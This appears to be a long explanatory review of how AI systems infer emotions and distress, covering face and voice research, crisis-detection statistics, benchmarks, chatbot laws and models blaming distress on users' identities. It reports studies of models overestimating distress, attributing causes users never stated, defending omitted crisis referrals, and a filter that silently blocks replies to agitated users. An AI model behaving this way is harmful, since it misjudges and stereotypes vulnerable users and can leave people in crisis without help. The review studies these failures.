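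Observers and speakers agreed much more in the second collection, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Its speakers were acting, and they rated themselves later, after watching their recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the difference. Someone who watches a recording of themselves is partly an observer, so the two sets of labels may have converged without either getting closer to the original feeling.

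The models did much better when the content mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each passage was from 1 to 5. In the monologues, the same model's valence estimates scored 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and near zero at levels 1 and 2. So a system may estimate a speaker's emotions fairly well when they describe a bereavement but not at all when they describe a bus route. The finding is tentative because the model that rated the passages also produced the best predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand. If the finding holds, a system could use significance ratings to decide when to withhold an emotion label.

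### The dispute over faces

Researchers have argued longest about faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for six emotions and concluded that it does not justify inferring a person's emotional state from facial movements. The paper examined the view that each basic emotion has a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger, that observers can use to identify it. It assessed reliability, meaning how often people who feel an emotion make the predicted face, and specificity, meaning how rarely people make that face when they do not feel the emotion.

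People often feel an emotion without showing the facial expression expected of it. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of people in whom experimenters or events had aroused an emotion. The emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression averaged 0.30. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, with raised cheeks and creased eyes, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

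Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the predicted face without the emotion. Suppose a worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 23% of that time. If she also scowls during 5% of the rest of the day, when she is concentrating or has the sun in her eyes, Bayes' rule gives a 19% probability that a given scowl means anger. If she scowls during only 1% of the rest of the day, the probability is 55%. The inputs other than the 23% are invented, but they show that the reliability of a system that labels individuals depends heavily on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Software that detects a lowered brow more accurately doesn't help if the person lowered it for another reason.

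*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that the association Durán and Fernández-Dols found is substantial, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of pooled effects in social and personality psychology. This is a fair objection to the claim that faces carry no emotional information, but Barrett and colleagues do not make that claim. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research on expressions, treats it as generally agreed that some displays accompany particular emotions more often than chance, though the link is weak and variable. An effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can still be far too small for labelling one person, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation.

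Other evidence for faces is stronger. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared the output of FaceReader, a commercial program, with self-reports in two groups. For valence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.87, although the first has a wide confidence interval, from 0.14 to 0.69. For arousal, which is much the same as activation, neither group showed a significant correlation. The result for voices is similar. Observers and machines can often tell whether someone feels good or bad, but have little success telling how stirred up they are.

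*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people reacting to stimuli and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces probably carry more information than six emotion categories can represent. Some defenders also no longer rely on the face alone. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they include voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body among the signals. A camera that analyses only faces therefore misses some of the signals this revised theory includes.

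Recent vision-language models, which process images and text together, are better at matching observers' ratings, but this does not show that they can tell what a person feels. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) finds that such models can go from below to above the level of expert agreement on facial emotion, depending on how the researcher extracts their ratings. For the benchmark, four psychology experts rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits on 40 emotions, and they agreed little on most of the emotions. Because the portraits don't show real people, there are no self-reports to check the experts' ratings against.

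In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model described the emotions of people exchanging objects with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of human observers in one study, but only 0.69 to participants' own reports in another. The two studies used different data, and participants reported their feelings only after the exchange, so some of the gap may come from memory or second thoughts.

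### Short lists and missing context

Many classifiers must choose from a fixed list, and this can create an emotion out of very little. A standard classifier computes a raw score *z* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(label *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a classifier has six emotions and no neutral option. For "The meeting is now at three", it gives joy a score of 2 and the other five emotions 0. Joy then gets a probability of about 60%. If the developers add a neutral label and it scores 4, joy's probability falls to 11%, although its score is still 2. The missing hypothesis in the medication robot's list had the same effect as the missing neutral label. However, the results of Li and colleagues show that having a neutral option isn't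 enough, because a model may hardly ever choose it.

Much of the older research on faces has this problem too. Barrett and colleagues describe a review of 87 studies of how people perceive emotion, 83 of which had participants pick from a short list of words. Participants can then reach the expected answer by elimination, and they can rarely answer that no word fits. When people can use their own words, they may describe a scowling face as confused, hungry or wanting to avoid company. High agreement in a forced-choice study is therefore partly a result of the list, and the same may be true of the accuracy of a classifier that learns from such answers.

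The wording of a question can also affect whether a model rejects a wrong description of someone's emotion. In *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) showed three smaller models a support conversation and asked about an exaggerated or weakened version of the person's emotion. The models rejected the description less often when the wording changed from "Is the seeker feeling…?" to "Clearly, the seeker is feeling…". The exaggerated versions are the better test, because a weakened description may still be partly true and agreeing with it is not always a mistake. The models also rejected the exaggerated versions less often as the question became more leading. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

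Classifiers also often lack context. In *Context Reconsidered*, a cropped photograph of a woman's face changes meaning once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested the effect of context more systematically, using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Raters also inferred different emotions from the photographs when they could read the scenario. The same problem affects text. Many of the posts on which Li and colleagues found poor agreement were Reddit replies, which the labellers saw without the rest of the thread.

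### How a language model arrives at a label

Researchers can now trace part of the computation that produces an emotion label. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) studied seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content, which makes it easier to interpret than a single neuron. They gave the models 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, ended each prompt with "the emotion implied is:", and compared the scores for six words: anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

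Shu and colleagues switched features off one at a time and measured how much the score for an emotion changed. About 250 features per model had strong effects on particular emotions. These features appear from the middle layers onwards, and those in later layers have larger effects. In one model, switching off the earliest of them changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, while switching off those in the final layers changed up to about 80%.

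The models represent fear with a few strong features and disgust with many weak ones. The disgust features tend to be active together with the features for anger. When the researchers copied disgust features from one text into the processing of another, the answer often became anger. Features for surprise similarly tend to be active alongside those for joy. These overlaps help explain mistakes such as labeling a disgusted person angry.

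In the experiment most useful for understanding over-attribution, amplifying the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and had little effect on most other emotions. Amplifying the surprise features made almost all the scores worse. These features were already weakly active in some texts about other emotions, so amplifying them made surprise score higher than the correct answer. A model can therefore attribute surprise to someone because of a weak signal that happens to outweigh the others, and its one-word output doesn't show how weak the signal was.

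Adjusting all the features together worked better. When Shu and colleagues trained one multiplier per feature, average F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.70 on the main collection. On two outside collections, it rose from 0.41 to 0.46 and from 0.43 to 0.49. These smaller gains suggest that some of the improvement was specific to the training data.

The experiment cannot show how a model decides whether a text expresses any emotion, because all six permitted answers were emotions. Some of the overlap between disgust and anger may be correct, since people often feel both and each text had only one label. The models tested are also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may organise emotions differently.

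## Why systems overestimate distress, and what missed crises cost

It rarely matters if a chatbot mistakes a pleased user for an excited one. Mistakes about distress matter more because chatbots often respond to apparent distress by setting aside the user's question, suggesting a helpline or passing the conversation to another model. A false positive can disrupt an ordinary conversation, while a missed crisis can leave a person in danger without help.

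### Distress that other readers did not see

In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) tested whether language models tend to overestimate or underestimate distress. They collected 9,587 judgments from 321 people on 1,198 Reddit posts from six forums, which serve men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. At least four insiders and four outsiders rated each post. Insiders shared the forum's identity and knew where the post came from, though only about a third had used the forum before. Outsiders saw only the text. Everyone chose between no distress, mild distress, and moderate or worse distress. A statistical model then merged each group's ratings into one label per post, giving less weight to inconsistent raters.

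The insiders' label was the standard for judging both the outsiders and the models. But the insiders were observers too, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts how they felt. "Overestimating" therefore means seeing more distress than the writer's community saw, and a writer who hid their feelings well may have been worse off than either group thought.

| Reader | Same as insiders | Rated higher | Rated lower |
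|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 10% | 34% |

The table gives results for the reasoning versions of three open-weight models, Olmo, Ministral and Qwen3. Outsiders erred about equally in both directions, so a lack of community knowledge does not by itself explain why these models rated so many posts too high. Aquilina and colleagues say the models have an inflated distress prior, because they behave as if distress were more common than it is.

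The open-weight models did worst on posts that insiders rated as showing no distress or mild distress. They labelled 31–44% of these correctly, and most of their errors overstated the distress. They labelled an average of 85% correctly when insiders rated the distress moderate or worse. Part of this contrast comes from the scale. No rating is lower than "none", so even random guesses would tend to be too high for posts at the bottom of the scale. The table is better evidence of a bias, because outsiders used the same scale and did not tend to rate posts too high or too low.

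GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each overestimated about half of the posts in which insiders saw no distress. Yet across the whole sample, GPT-5's errors look almost exactly like the outsiders', so the evidence that its prior is inflated is weaker than for Gemini or the open-weight models. Claude Opus 4 overestimated only 21.5% of the no-distress posts, but it rated a third of all posts too low. When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its overestimates at the lower end stayed the same, while the share of moderate-or-worse posts that it underestimated rose from 39% to 47%. All three companies have since released newer models, which may err differently.

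Overall scores would have hidden most of this, as with the emotion labels for social media posts. On a measure that counts the three severity levels equally, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3 matched the insiders' label slightly better than a typical insider did.

The researchers had also used keywords and another language model to choose most of the posts, picking ones that seemed likely to express distress. Emotional wording could have misled the models more often in such a sample. On 240 posts drawn at random, the open-weight models' accuracy at the lower end rose to 54%. Overestimates were still the most common error for both these models and Gemini, so the selection did not create the problem, though it made it look bigger.

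### What the models fixed on

Aquilina and colleagues read the written reasoning of two of the open-weight models on 37 posts. Such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the patterns they found are only suggestive.

The models often gave too much weight to one striking phrase. One person asked how other men with high incomes and no family feel about their lives, and added, "Honestly, I lost all hope." Both models rated the post moderate or worse with high confidence, because their instructions listed explicit hopelessness as a sign of that level. The person didn't mention trouble sleeping, working or getting through the day. The human raters had the same instructions, but people know that "lost all hope" can also describe a minor disappointment.

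The models also inferred effects on daily life that posters had not described. One poster wrote of an "existential crisis" because her partners said they did not feel needed. Insiders rated this mild. Qwen3 treated the phrase as a sign of worthlessness and the partners' complaint as evidence that her relationships were suffering, which together put the post over the threshold for moderate distress. This resembles the double counting described earlier, since one complaint supplied two apparently separate symptoms.

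Outsiders made some of the same mistakes. One veteran wrote that Fourth of July fireworks made him feel he was about to lose touch with reality. Other veterans rated the post mild, apparently because they knew the experience was common and came every year, while outsiders rated it moderate or worse. Another veteran had once attempted suicide but was now stable and back at work. Other veterans saw no current distress in his post, while outsiders chose the highest level. In the random sample, outsiders also thought the writer was seeking support in 86% of the veterans' posts they judged, compared with 63% for veterans. Here outsiders over-attributed a desire rather than a feeling, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

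Outsiders can miss distress too. One veteran insisted that he was not in a crisis and wanted no pity, then described going to bed with clenched hands, unsure whether he was having a heart attack. Insiders rated his distress moderate or worse, while outsiders rated it only mild. The models repeated outsiders' overestimates more often than their underestimates. They were also too high on 64–89% of the 210 posts that outsiders rated higher than insiders did, but too low on only 13–41% of the 231 posts that outsiders rated lower.

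### Why adding context overcorrected

An obvious remedy is to tell the model who is writing. Aquilina and colleagues told the open-weight models which forum each post came from and asked them to read it as a member would. In one version, they also supplied example posts that the insiders had labeled.

With the examples, overestimates fell in all six communities, but underestimates rose. Total errors fell in five communities, but only by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. On the men's forum, overestimates fell from 27% to 24% while underestimates rose from 12% to 18%, so total errors rose. On the women's forum, underestimates roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%.

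Qwen3's reasoning about one post suggests how this happened. A veteran wrote that he felt guilty about an upcoming disability rating and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. Insiders rated the post mild. Without context, Qwen3 interpreted the phrase as a veiled reference to suicide and rated the distress moderate or worse. With the examples, it likened the post to a procedural question about benefits that insiders had labelled "none", and gave it the same label despite the mention of self-harm.

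In Bayesian terms, the context mostly lowered the prior. A lower prior for distress makes the model less likely to infer distress from any post, which reduces false positives but increases misses. Reducing both errors requires better likelihoods, informed by knowledge such as that veterans often play down their troubles and that many of them dread fireworks. A label like "veteran" provides little of that knowledge, and it can cause a separate error, in which the model attributes the person's distress to their identity.

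### Why most alarms can be false

Aquilina and colleagues did not measure how often models wrongly declare a suicidal crisis, which is a larger error than mistaking a calm post for a mildly distressed one. Crisis detectors would also have difficulty even if their priors were right, because very few of the people they monitor are in crisis.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

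A detector's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Bayes' rule combines these with the base rate to give the probability that a flagged person is in crisis.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 1,350 of the users in crisis and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, are correct.

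| What the detector checks | Base rate | Specificity | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users over a week | 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Users over a week | 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Single messages | 0.05% | 99% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Single messages | 0.05% | 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

The base rate for messages also comes from OpenAI and includes both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, because OpenAI's post doesn't give either figure for its own detectors.

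Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but checking every message can undo that gain. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that week, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, since someone whose ordinary vocabulary resembles that of distress could set off the detector repeatedly.

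In a footnote, OpenAI compares this difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases. The same difficulty affects the estimate of 0.15%. If that figure were simply the share of users a detector flagged, the detector's specificity would have to be at least about 99.85%, or the false alarms alone would exceed the total. OpenAI says small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its figures considerably.

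### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is right 12% of the time may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in crisis, *M* the harm that a response would prevent if they are, and *F* the harm it would do if they are not. Responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

At 12%, there are about 7.4 false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile if *M* is more than 7.4 times *F*. Adding a helpline number to a reply easily meets this threshold, because it might save a life and only briefly irritates other users. Calling the user's mother might also save a life, but it needs better evidence because a false alarm could frighten her and reveal what the user had said in confidence.

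The test applies to what a system does, not to what it claims. A chatbot can sensibly offer a helpline number to someone who is probably fine, as long as it does not tell them that they are in crisis. A reply that opens with "Stop. Take a breath." already makes that claim, because it treats the user as if they are panicking. Developers could therefore remove much of the over-attribution in crisis detection by changing what the system says after an alarm, without changing the detector.

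A company can also make its first response to possible distress invisible to the user. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was beginning to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which the company said apply its safety guidelines more consistently. By late October, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If the second model detects no problem and answers the question, a false alarm does the user little harm.

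Routing can thus serve as a second test. Suppose the 11,335 flagged users from the first row of the table go to a model that recognises 90% of real crises and correctly clears 95% of false alarms. It confirms 1,215 real crises and 499 false ones, which raises the share of correct alarms from 12% to 71%. However, another 135 crises are missed if the second model treats everyone it clears as an ordinary user. The improvement also depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both rely on phrases like "lost all hope", the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

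OpenAI's published results cover real crises more than false alarms. Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in 630 difficult cases involving self-harm or suicide. In a larger automated test, it complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, which is a sensible way to find dangerous replies, but such a test cannot show how often the model treats an ordinary complaint as an emergency. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

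OpenAI has also described the opposite failure, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have, the usual reason is that a classifier rated the content as less severe than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering a threshold finds more real cases but also flags more people who are fine. If a change raised sensitivity from 90% to 99% but cut specificity from 99.9% to 99%, it would find 135 more people in crisis per million users and add nearly 9,000 false alarms, or about 67 for each extra person found. Many people would accept that many false alarms if the people flagged were shown a helpline number, but few would if they were visited by the police.

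### What a missed crisis costs

Some users disclose a crisis only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and attributed this to her job search. She died by suicide. Her family's explanation was reasonable given what they knew, but it shows why caution about inferring distress can be dangerous when someone has confided in only one listener.

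After Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI in 2025. His family says a chatbot played a role in his death. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) credits the case with shaping how American lawmakers think about chatbots. A company facing such a lawsuit has a strong reason to tolerate false alarms, since a user who gets an unwanted helpline number has much less to sue over.

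A system can also recognise a crisis and still fail the user. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The article was apparently describing *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI. The study tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's part. Clinicians also agreed on a list of things a good reply should do in each conversation. A panel of three language models checked the replies against these lists, and it agreed with clinicians' verdicts about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

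In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one step towards getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The best model's rate was 15.9%. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though sometimes the route was vague, or the model had mentioned it earlier and then dropped it. The other 5.5% offered none. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to help in about 2% of the crises they recognised.

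The claim that models spot distress well also needs qualifying. The median model met 82.5% of the individual criteria for recognition, but across the 25 models, replies met all of them in only about 68% of conversations. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20% of the criteria. Some of these failures may reflect how replies were worded rather than a failure to recognize distress. Clinicians agreed less about recognition than about anything else they scored, because the criteria did not specify whether a reply had to name the user's distress or could show understanding in other ways. A benchmark that rewards naming distress gives developers a reason to train models to tell users what they feel, and those models may do so with all users.

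*DistressBench* could not detect that side effect, because every conversation in it involves someone who needs help. A model that treated every user as being in crisis would lose no points for recognition. Aquilina and colleagues included many people who were not distressed, but they asked for a severity rating and did not study chatbot replies. A developer who relied on either study alone could make one error much worse without noticing. A fair test would include both users in crisis and users who are only exasperated, joking or tired, and would report the rates of missed crises and false alarms.

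Models seem to have the most trouble when signs of distress are subtle. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company mpathic, including 300 role-played conversations about suicide that 50 clinicians designed. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. The same kind of ambiguous remark can lead one model to wrongly infer distress and another to miss it, so testing a detector only on explicit statements will understate both kinds of error.

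Reducing false alarms does not always mean missing more crises. One of the services that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, evidently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalating agitation, but in only 0.8% of those in which someone was planning suicide. The filter was responding to heated language. Lowering its threshold would block replies to more upset people and might detect few of those who were calmly planning suicide, but a filter that used better evidence could reduce both errors.

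The models also did not respond better as the danger grew. Their average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Rein and colleagues later showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, and the models usually preferred their own. When the missing step was a referral, they defended leaving it out 39% of the time. Some of those defences may be sound, since clinicians disagree about such cases too. Better detection won't fix these omissions, because the model has already recognised the crisis and still defends leaving out the referral.

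### Laws that require detection

Several governments now require companies to look for users in crisis. New York's companion chatbot law, S3008C, has been in force since November 2025. Just Security describes it as focused on detecting suicidal ideation, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer. Oregon and Washington have passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

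China's rules go further and cover strong feelings as well as suicidal intent. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate a personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or educational tools. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), when a user shows "extreme emotions" the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. When it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must supply that contact when they sign up. A provider whose violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

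The Chinese rules thus reserve the heavier response for grave states and require only a light one for vague states, which roughly fits the test for acting on a doubtful alarm. Contacting a parent or spouse is still risky if a detector alone triggers the call. With the detector in the first row of the table, about 88 of every 100 calls would concern someone who was not in crisis. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft rules also required providers to pass suicide and self-harm cases to human operators. An operator who read the conversation first could prevent many of those calls.

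California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that operators must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", but that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. People injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue.

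From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the reports must include a description of the operator's detection protocols and the number of times it referred someone to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that a detector was finding more people in danger or that it was flagging more people who were fine. An earlier version of the bill would have required two more revealing figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot, rather than the user, brought it up.

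## Beliefs and causes of distress that the user never stated

A chatbot can be right that someone is distressed but wrong about why. People who describe their troubles leave out most of their lives, so any explanation a model offers must rely partly on things they did not write. Models often fill the gap with what is typical of a group the user belongs to or what people usually mean in that kind of conversation. They may then attribute to the user a belief, an agreement or a cause of distress that the user never mentioned.

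### Distress blamed on identity

In *CompAlssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by adding one sentence to posts about distress. They used 654 Reddit posts in which people expressed suicidal thoughts, 500 social media posts about self-harm, and 153 milder Reddit posts about loneliness or feeling unloved. They left out posts that mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

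Six models answered every post in 16 versions. One version was the original, and each of the others began with an added sentence such as "I'm an immigrant." Nine of these sentences gave a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), four gave a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian), and two gave only an occupation (student or teacher). The rest of the post never changed, so if a reply blamed the writer's distress on their identity, the model had supplied that link itself. Another language model judged whether each reply made the link. One of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and disagreed with one.

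The table shows how often replies treated the disclosed identity as a cause of distress when the prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful answer.

| Model | Posts | Marginalised identities | Majority identities | Immigrants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Suicidal thoughts | 4.6% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Self-harm | 8.7% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Suicidal thoughts | 4.8% | 0.5% | 11% |
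| Qwen3.5-9B | Self-harm | 8.9% | 0.2% | 20% |
| All six models | Suicidal thoughts | 1.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| All six models | Self-harm | 3.6% | 0.1% | 11% |
| All six models | Loneliness | 5.8% | 0.3% | 14% |

Most of the effect comes from Gemini and Qwen. Phi-4-mini's replies almost never attributed distress to identity, and those of the other three models (GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama-3.1-8B) did so only slightly more often after a marginalised disclosure than after a majority one. Some of these small differences may be noise. The judge flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to suicidal posts in which the writer had disclosed nothing, so a rate of 1% or 2% is weak evidence of an effect. The rates for immigrants are far too high to dismiss as noise.

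Models attributed distress to the writer's identity more often when responding to the milder posts than to the suicidal ones. Perhaps a post about suicide prompts a standard crisis reply, which leaves less room for speculation about the writer's life.

One writer had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was struggling after surgery, and was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post began with "I'm White", the model's summary of these pressures included "financial worries". When the post began with "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote almost the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status", which the writer had never given as a cause of distress.

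In another case, disclosing a sexual orientation changed the feeling that the model attributed to the writer, who wanted to die and was worried about their husband's reaction. The model described a burden of shame about the writer's emotions after "I'm straight", but "shame about your bisexuality" after "I'm bisexual".

A standard safety evaluation would have missed this. Within each model, the rates at which replies recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority disclosures. No model was more likely to refuse after a marginalised disclosure. Other risks, such as inattention or inaccurate information, were also about as common in replies to both groups, with one small exception for Gemini. In the example, the immigrant got the same kind of help as the White writer, but the reply also misdescribed the immigrant's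 problems.

The models attributed distress to identity most often when replying to immigrants, but they suggested a specialised service in fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants. They suggested one, such as the Trevor Project, in 15–28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

### When the group is a fair guess

Goel and colleagues accept that an unsupported link may be true, since discrimination and stigma do cause distress across marginalised groups, and that a reply naming them could make the writer feel understood. The researchers inserted the identities themselves, so it is unknown how often the links would have been true of real writers. They also did not ask users how such replies felt.

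A fact about a group gives only a prior probability, which a model should update using the post itself. Suppose immigration status troubles 30% of distressed immigrants, and 80% of those people would say so in a post about what is wrong. If an immigrant's post lists other troubles but not this one, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is also a cause at about 8%. If fear or shame kept most people quiet, so that only 40% would mention it, the probability would be about 20%. In both invented examples, the writer's silence lowers the probability from 30%, and a model that relies on the group alone ignores that evidence.

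However, people rarely open a plea for help with an irrelevant fact, so someone who begins with "I'm an immigrant" may be hinting that it matters. Any listener might draw that conclusion, and the experiment's fixed opening sentence may have encouraged it. Goel and colleagues did not test identities mentioned mid-story, where the hint would be weaker.

But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the models hardly ever drew the same conclusion from "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher". They also attributed distress to being Muslim at most 1.6% of the time, although Muslims face discrimination too. The models seem to associate some groups with hardship and not others, and these associations poorly match how much hardship each group actually faces.

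Goel and colleagues call the pattern *compassionate othering*. They take the term from research on medical students, whose stories about refugee patients expressed real concern but described the patients mainly in terms of hardships the students presumed they had suffered. The sympathy makes the error harder to spot. Evaluators who score replies for empathy may even reward it, since some measures of empathy give credit for interpreting the person's experience.

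### A prompt that left less room for theories

The team also ran every post with a longer prompt they had written with a clinician. In it, they told the model to sort the post silently into one of three levels of concern and gave instructions for each. For a crisis, the reply had to express concern, acknowledge the distress in a sentence or two, point to emergency help and ask whether the writer was safe. They asked for fewer than about 150 words and ruled out general advice and coping exercises.

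Across the six models, the share of replies that blamed distress on a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% for the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% for the self-harm posts. Models offered crisis resources in 93–100% of replies.

The clinical prompt contains no instruction about identity, so it probably worked by leaving little space for explanations of any kind. The models also engaged less with the writer's identity in general, even when doing so might have been useful. The prompt did not reduce MedGemma's rate for disabled writers with suicidal thoughts, which was 1.4% under the ordinary prompt and 1.8% under the clinical one.

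A better prompt might distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it explains the distress. Only the assertion needs evidence that the post doesn't contain. The system could instead ask the writer whether the two are connected.

### Guesses from indirect cues

Models can act on an identity that the user never stated. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which indirect demographic cues affected models' recommendations and the characteristics they inferred, sometimes even when the cues conflicted with the identity the user had stated. Overriding a stated identity is a more serious fault than guessing an unstated one, because the user has already given the model better information. The influence of indirect cues is also harder for users to notice than that of an explicit statement such as "I'm an immigrant", where the user can see what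 prompted the reply.

The data scientist James Zou similarly warns in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that a model that builds a picture of its user to personalise its answers could rely on stereotypes and misjudge who the user is or what they need. Zou adds that developers can't guard against every bias in advance, since models sometimes develop biases that nobody predicted.

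Inferring a belief from such cues means guessing the user's group and then guessing the belief from the group, and each step adds error. Suppose a model guesses from someone's phrasing that they belong to a certain group, and such guesses are right 80% of the time. If 70% of the group holds some political view, against 40% of everyone else, the probability that this user holds it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64%. That might justify slightly changing which examples the model chooses, but not addressing the user as a supporter, which would be wrong more than a third of the time.

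### Overriding a belief that the user has stated

In the simplest case of belief attribution, the user states the belief, so the system should not have to guess. For example, a user writes "I believe that humans only use 10% of our brains" and asks what fraction they believe people use. The answer is 10%, even though the claim is a myth. In Zou's account, ChatGPT would not acknowledge the belief, but asked for more context and explained that the claim was a myth.

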